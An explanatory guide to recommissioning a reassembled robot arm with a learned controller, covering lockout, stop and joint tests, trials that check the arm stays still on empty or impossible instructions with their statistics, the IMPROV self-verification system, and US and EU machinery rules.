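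A good record can even make a fault harder to notice. The Embraer's pilots had checked their controls before every flight for years, and the ailerons had presumably moved the right way each time. People who have watched a robot's joint respond correctly many times are likely to see what they expect the next time.

The behaviour of an arm with a learned controller depends on the model's weights, the software that runs the model, the position of the cameras and the accuracy of the joint readings. This makes it harder to tell what has stayed the same after reassembly, though the owner may still think of the arm as one robot with one record. Changing a part that seems unrelated to the model, such as a camera bracket, can make earlier tests of how the arm responds to "stay still" unreliable.

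Good behaviour after the repair is better evidence, but only for the components the robot has used. VV17 flew normally for eight minutes because the upper stage's nozzle was not used until then. A reassembled arm could likewise sort parts all morning with five joints, then move out of control the first time a task needs the sixth.

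## Returning a reassembled robot to service

A reassembled robot needs a series of checks, which engineers call *recommissioning*, before anyone relies on it. The checks follow a fixed order because the early ones make the later ones safe. For example, the technician should confirm that the stop works before testing whether joint 2 turns the right way.

### Nine steps for the reassembled arm

| Step | Pass criterion |
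|---|---|
| 1. Lock the motor power off | Nothing happens when somebody tries to start the arm |
| 2. Compare parts, firmware and settings with the record | Every difference has an explanation and a test |
| 3. Revoke old credentials and clear queued commands | An old login fails, and the queues are still empty after a restart |
| 4. Power the electronics while the drives can't produce torque | The bus carries no unexpected setpoints, and each angle reading follows its own joint |
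| 5. Prove the stop functions | Each stop removes torque by itself, and releasing it starts nothing |
| 6. Move one joint at a time, slowly | The right joint moves in the right direction by the right amount, every time |
| 7. Recalibrate | The gripper finds a fixed point to within 2 mm from several postures |
| 8. Test the learned controller | No starts in 200 trials of each kind of input that should not start it, while ordinary instructions still work |
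| 9. Widen speed and workspace in stages | At each stage, the arm stops within the planned distance and makes no unexplained movement |

The figures are examples for this arm, not limits from a standard. When a step fails, the technician corrects the fault and goes back to the earliest step that the correction could affect.

### Before the motors have power

In step 1, the technician opens the switch that isolates the motor supply, padlocks it and keeps the key. This procedure, called *lockout*, prevents a colleague in another room from restoring power while somebody has a hand in a joint. Safe torque off is not a substitute, because it leaves the supply connected and a wiring mistake during the repair may have disabled the function. The technician then tries to start the arm to check that the padlock is on the right switch. The arm also needs a prop, because it can fall even with the power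 locked off.

The record in step 2 should date from before the repair. It lists part numbers, firmware versions and settings. For large files, such as the VLA's weights, it can hold a *hash*, a short value computed from the file that changes if the file does. Without a record, the technician has to treat everything as changed. Copying all the old settings back is risky, because a new drive may need different ones and an old joint's stored zero position doesn't fit its replacement.

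Step 3 prevents old users and old orders from moving the arm as soon as it has power. A replacement computer may arrive with another workshop's logins, and the computer it replaced may still hold a valid login for this arm. Old commands can remain in the planner's job list, in the joint controller's last target or in the context of a language-model agent. The technician should check the queues after a restart, because some programs save their queue to disk and reload it. The agent needs a new session, in which the operator repeats any order that still applies, such as "leave joint 4 alone".

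Many drives have a separate low-voltage supply for their electronics. In step 4 the technician switches this supply on, leaves the motor supply locked off, and records the bus traffic with a laptop that doesn't transmit. If setpoints appear that nobody ordered, the technician can find the source by unplugging one device at a time until they stop, since the frames don't identify their sender.

The angle sensors now work too, so the technician can test them by hand. With the arm supported and the brake on joint 2 released, the technician lifts the joint by 10 degrees and watches the screen:

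- If the angle of joint 3 changes instead, the sensor cables are swapped.
- If the angle of joint 2 falls, its sensor is reversed.
- If it rises by only 2.5 degrees, the drive expects a sensor with four times as many counts per turn.

Checking for these faults by hand is much safer than finding them under power. It also catches the double reversal of motor and sensor, which is hard to notice once the motors run.

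### Stops first, then one joint

Step 5 comes before any movement because the technician may need the stop during the first one. The drives need motor power for this test, so the technician keeps the brakes closed and sets the torque limit below what the brakes can hold. Even a reversed joint then stays where it is. The technician presses each emergency-stop button, releases the enabling switch and turns off the tablet, one at a time, because a working stop could hide a broken one if they acted together. A heartbeat that only triggers a hold fails the test, because holding makes a reversed joint run away.

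On Spot, this step includes setting up the software stop again. According to Boston Dynamics, a new configuration clears every previously registered endpoint, including forgotten tablets. It also makes the robot behave as if a client had ordered an immediate power cut, so the robot should be sitting down first. The first check-in from each new endpoint always returns an "incorrect response" status, which the technician can ignore. The proper test is to stop an endpoint's check-ins and see whether the motors lose power.

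The operator originally wanted to move joint 2 by five degrees. That movement has to wait until step 6, and two degrees are enough. At one degree per second, the joint takes two seconds to turn that far and moves a gripper mounted 0.8 metres away by 2.8 cm, which is visible but slow enough to stop. The drive can also cut torque automatically if the joint is more than one degree from where it should be.

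An arm with six joints has 12 movements to test, two directions for each joint. A second person who doesn't know the command should watch from outside the arm's reach and say which joint moved and which way. The operator then compares the answer with the command. This guards against people's tendency to see what they expect, which probably misled the Embraer's pilots. The wheels of the base need the same test, with the base on blocks so it can't drive away.

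Recalibration comes in step 7 because it requires movement, and because the arm's software limits are only as accurate as its zero positions. The technician moves each joint to a mark on the housing and stores that angle. The operator then commands the gripper to a fixed point, such as the tip of a screw, from several postures, because an error in one joint may matter much more in some postures than in others. At 0.8 metres, a tolerance of 2 mm corresponds to an error of about 0.14 degrees in a single joint. The cameras need a similar check before the next step, since the VLA chooses its movements from their images.

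### Testing the learned controller

Jang and colleagues have published the code for their start-suppression tests, and their list of inputs is a good basis for step 8. The list contains empty, neutral, nonsensical and impossible instructions, as well as requests for absent objects. The arm should stay still for all of them.

The trials should cover the whole command path, including any gate or interlock, because none of the six original checkpoints held still without one. During each trial, everyone stays out of reach, the speed limit is at its lowest and the operator holds an enabling switch. A held arm moves by only a few millimetres, so the workshop could count any movement of more than 1 cm as a start. Each trial should last as long as the arm will have to wait in practice, because small movements add up.

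The wording should vary as well. When Jang and colleagues used six sentences about absent objects, each sentence produced a similar pattern of outcomes in all four related checkpoints that received it. The robot's behavior therefore seems to depend heavily on the particular sentence, so 200 trials of "open the refrigerator door" show little about how it will respond to "fetch the ladder".

The workshop tests also have to include ordinary instructions, because an arm with a broken cable would pass every test of whether it stays still, and a gate can block good commands along with bad ones.

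An arm that fails step 8 may still be useful. The workshop can disconnect the VLA and operate the arm with joint commands and scripts, which don't depend on the model.

### What 200 clean trials prove

Suppose the arm receives an empty instruction 200 times and never starts. If its true rate of unwanted starts is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^{200}$. That chance falls to 5% when

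$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/200} \approx 1.5\%.$$

So a robot that wrongly starts in 1.5% of trials would still pass the test one time in twenty. Another common method, the *Wilson interval*, gives a slightly higher limit:

$$\frac{z^2}{n + z^2} = \frac{1.96^2}{200 + 1.96^2} \approx 1.9\%,$$

where $n$ is the number of trials and $z = 1.96$ is the usual value for 95% confidence. Jang and colleagues report this interval, 0.0% to 1.9%, for a checkpoint that held still in none of 200 episodes with impossible orders. The limits differ mainly because the first method puts the whole 5% risk of error on the upper side, while the Wilson interval divides it between a lower and an upper limit.

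Whether 1.5% is acceptable depends on how often the situation arises. If a speech recogniser sends the arm an empty text 20 times a day, 1.5% means an unwanted start about every three days. Lower limits take many more trials. The table uses the first method and assumes 30 seconds per trial:

| Trials without a start | Upper limit on the true rate | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 7.2% | 20 minutes |
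| 200 | 1.5% | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 8 hours 20 minutes |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 25 hours |

The first row shows why the pass criterion requires 200 trials of each kind of input. Splitting 200 trials among five kinds would leave only 40 for each.

The trials may also be less independent than they look. Jang and colleagues found that starting positions from the same task tend to lead to similar behaviour, and they allowed for this when they calculated most of their intervals. In an extreme case, if a workshop ran 20 trials in each of ten table layouts and got the same result every time within a layout, the 200 trials would be only as informative as ten, for which the limit is 26%. Varying the layout, the lighting and the arm's starting position makes the 200 trials more informative.

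Repeating a failed test until the robot passes does not solve the problem either. A robot with a true rate of 1.5% has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. After a start, the technician should look for the cause, correct it and begin a new count. The record should include the failed attempt.

### Replacing the model

A new model needs its own tests, even if it has the same name and performs the same tasks. The trials measured how one set of weights responded, and training can change that response without lowering the success rate on ordinary instructions. Among the models that Jang and colleagues trained to hold still, changing the training seed was enough to turn a fairly still arm into a drifting one. Without an instruction, the official GR00T most often put the bowl on top of the cabinet, while their retrained version tended to put the wine bottle on the rack. An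 operator who had learned to keep the top of the cabinet clear would therefore be clearing the wrong place after such an update.

Thresholds don't carry over to a new model. The threshold for the gate that compares two predictions is based on the model's own random variation, so reusing the old one could block good commands or let nonsensical ones through. Even a newly measured threshold may not help, as with $\pi_{0.5}$.

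Not every change requires all nine steps:

| Change | Steps to repeat |
|---|---|
| Somebody unplugged a joint's cables | 1, 4 to 7 for that joint and its neighbours, then a short run of 9 |
| New drive | 1 to 7, then 9 |
| Moved camera | The camera part of 7, then 8 and 9 |
| New learned model, or new software to run it | 2, 8 and 9 |
| New wiring or settings for the stops | 1, 2, 5 and 9 |

### Widening speed and workspace

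The arm can pass the first eight steps without moving fast or carrying anything. In step 9, the workshop raises the gripper's speed limit from 0.1 to 0.25, 0.5 and finally 1 metre per second. The arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so it is 100 times greater at 1 m/s than at 0.1 m/s. If the stop takes effect after 0.1 seconds and the arm brakes at 2 m/s², the gripper travels 1.3 cm before stopping at the lowest speed and 35 cm at the highest. The technician should measure this distance at every stage and compare it with the distance used to place the barriers.

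Changing one thing at a time makes faults easier to trace. The workshop can raise the speed with an empty gripper in a small area, then enlarge the area, then add the 10 kg part, and finally let people come closer. Each stage should use every joint and tool. VV17 flew well until it needed a nozzle it had not yet used, and an arm can have a similar fault in a joint that the first stages leave idle.

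When the arm has passed, the technician saves its parts, settings, hashes and test results as the record for the next repair.

### Robots that write and check their own controllers

A modular robot arm consists of interchangeable joints and links, so the user can rebuild it for each new job. Nine manual steps after every change would make this impractical. *Effortless creation of safe robots from modules through self-programming and self-verification* (Althoff, Giusti and colleagues, 2019) presents IMPROV, a system in which the robot does part of the work itself.

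Each IMPROV module stores a description of itself, including its shape, mass and joint axes. After assembly, a central computer reads these descriptions and combines them into a model of the whole arm. The usual notation for an arm's joints allows several descriptions of the same arm, and a program can't choose between them as a person can. Althoff and colleagues added rules and two extra parameters so that each assembly has exactly one description. The computer uses the model to calculate the torques that a movement requires and to generate the joint controller. In their experiments, the arm's control performance stayed the same after they changed its composition.

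The second part of the system lets the arm work without a cage. The computer checks each short piece of movement before the arm carries it out:

1. The arm begins at rest. The computer plans the first piece of movement and a fail-safe manoeuvre that would bring the arm to a standstill from the end of that piece.
2. It calculates every place that a nearby person could reach before the arm has stopped.
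3. The arm starts only if neither the movement nor the fail-safe manoeuvre passes through any of those places.
4. While the arm moves, the computer plans and checks the next piece together with a new fail-safe manoeuvre. If the check succeeds in time, the arm continues. Otherwise it carries out the manoeuvre that has already passed.

This is a proof by induction. The arm is safe at the start, and each step leaves it with a verified way to stop. If the planning computer breaks down, the arm performs the last fail-safe manoeuvre. A person can therefore touch the arm only when it is standing still.

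In its simplest form, the reachable space around a point on the body is a ball with the radius

$$r(t) = \delta + v_{\max}\, t,$$

where $\delta$ is the measurement error in the person's position and $v_{\max}$ the highest speed a person is assumed to reach. With 2 m/s and an arm that needs 0.25 seconds to stop, the ball around a hand is 0.5 metres in radius, plus the measurement error. More detailed models of the human arm make the space smaller. The check takes about 0.12 milliseconds or less, without counting the time for sensing and communication, so the computer can repeat it hundreds of times a second.

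Althoff and colleagues tested the benefit of self-verification with 30 people aged 22 to 30, who fetched jigsaw pieces from a robot arm's workspace. The arm used self-verification for one group. For the other, it stopped whenever somebody entered a fixed zone. Self-verification reduced the arm's idle time by 36%, and both groups worked equally fast. The team did not reassemble the arm between trials, so the experiment did not test recovery from a rebuild.

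The proof also depends on several assumptions. The system has to know where people are, and in the study they wore infrared markers, which visitors to a workshop don't. The proof also assumes that people move no faster than the model allows. Althoff and colleagues checked their models against recordings of adults and left out children, sport, dance and acrobatics. The models enclosed all the remaining movements, but when the team halved the limits on speed and acceleration, some movements fell outside them. As tested, the method covers only arms whose joints form a single chain.

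After a repair, it is most important that the stored descriptions are correct. If a module contains the data of another type, or its angle sensor is fitted the wrong way round, the computer will verify movements for an arm that differs from the real one. Self-programming can replace much of step 2 and the manual modelling of the arm, but the stops, directions and zeros therefore still need physical tests. Self-verification also guards only against collisions with people, so a VLA whose movements pass the check could still turn on the stove.

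RobCo, a company that grew out of Althoff's research group, has since taken up the idea of self-programming modules. Althoff and colleagues named lengthy safety certification as a main obstacle to using their full system. They argue that an authority could certify the verification software once instead of certifying every new arrangement of modules. That would save a lot of work, but the authority would also need evidence for the sensors and the data in the modules.

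### Lockout rules in the United States

OSHA's *The control of hazardous energy (lockout/tagout)* requires US employers to control the energy in a machine during repairs and other servicing if an unexpected start or a release of stored energy could injure an employee. The standard has exceptions, including construction and agriculture.

Recommissioning requires power for tests, and the rules allow for this. OSHA's *Lockout/Tagout eTool* gives the sequence for restoring power temporarily to test or reposition a machine:

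1. Clear away tools and materials.
2. Move employees out of the area.
3. Remove the locks or tags.
4. Switch on the power and carry out the test.
5. Switch the power off again and reapply the energy controls before further work.

On the arm, this applies from step 5, or from step 4 if one switch supplies both the electronics and the motors. If joint 3 turns the wrong way in step 6, the technician must lock the power off again before reaching in to change the cable. People are tempted to skip this for a two-minute job because it is tedious. Before the final release, OSHA's *Release from Lockout/Tagout* requires a check that nobody has left tools or spare parts behind, that the machine's components are intact and that employees are in safe positions.

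### ISO 10218 and the EU Machinery Regulation

ISO 10218:2025 includes validation in the setup of a complete robot installation. After an arm is repaired, it makes sense to revalidate every safety function the repair affected, as well as the base and barriers if the repair affects them. The standard is voluntary, but in the European Union a machine that meets a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the legal requirements that standard covers.

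Those requirements will change on 20 January 2027, when the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery replaces an older directive. A correction in July 2023 moved the date from 14 January, according to IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. There is no period in which both sets of rules apply, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Owners can keep using existing machines that conform to the old directive, but ABB notes that a "substantial modification" after the start date brings a machine under the new rules.

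Since an amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission must instead add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation that apply by 2 August 2028. Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion piece, objects that AI safety components will have no AI-specific legal duties until then. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the general health and safety requirements still apply in full and that manufacturers can rely on standards written for the AI Act in the meantime. Both points are correct, and the lack of AI-specific duties matters most for devices such as a camera system that detects people and stops the arm.

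Another proposal, Omnibus IV, would make digital declarations of conformity compulsory for machinery from January 2027, according to *Machinery sector only industry excluded from transition period in Omnibus IV*, an industry statement in which FEM objects to the change. A workshop that has to issue a declaration should check which version of the rule is in force.

Whether a workshop has to issue one depends on the definition of a substantial modification. The change can be physical or digital, but it must meet all of these conditions:

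- It happens after the machine has gone on the market or into service.
- The manufacturer did not foresee or plan it.
- It creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk.
- It requires either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the existing safety control system, or additional measures to keep the machine stable or strong enough.

Anyone who makes such a change counts as the manufacturer and must assess the machine's conformity and declare it on their "sole responsibility". If the change affects the safety of only one machine in an assembly, the duties cover only that machine, so a workshop that modified the arm might not have to reassess the base. Private owners who modify a machine for their own use are exempt. The regulation also excludes machines specially built for research and temporary use in a laboratory.

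Replacing a drive with an identical one is an ordinary repair. Fitting a much longer forearm that the manufacturer did not plan for is probably a substantial modification if the arm then needs a light curtain and the workshop has to change the safety controller to process the curtain's signal.

A new VLA is harder to classify. It is a digital change and can increase the risk, but it falls outside the definition if the manufacturer planned for model updates or if the existing guards are still sufficient. A workshop could then replace the model without legally becoming the manufacturer, but it would still have to repeat all the trials in step 8 to find out whether the arm stays still.
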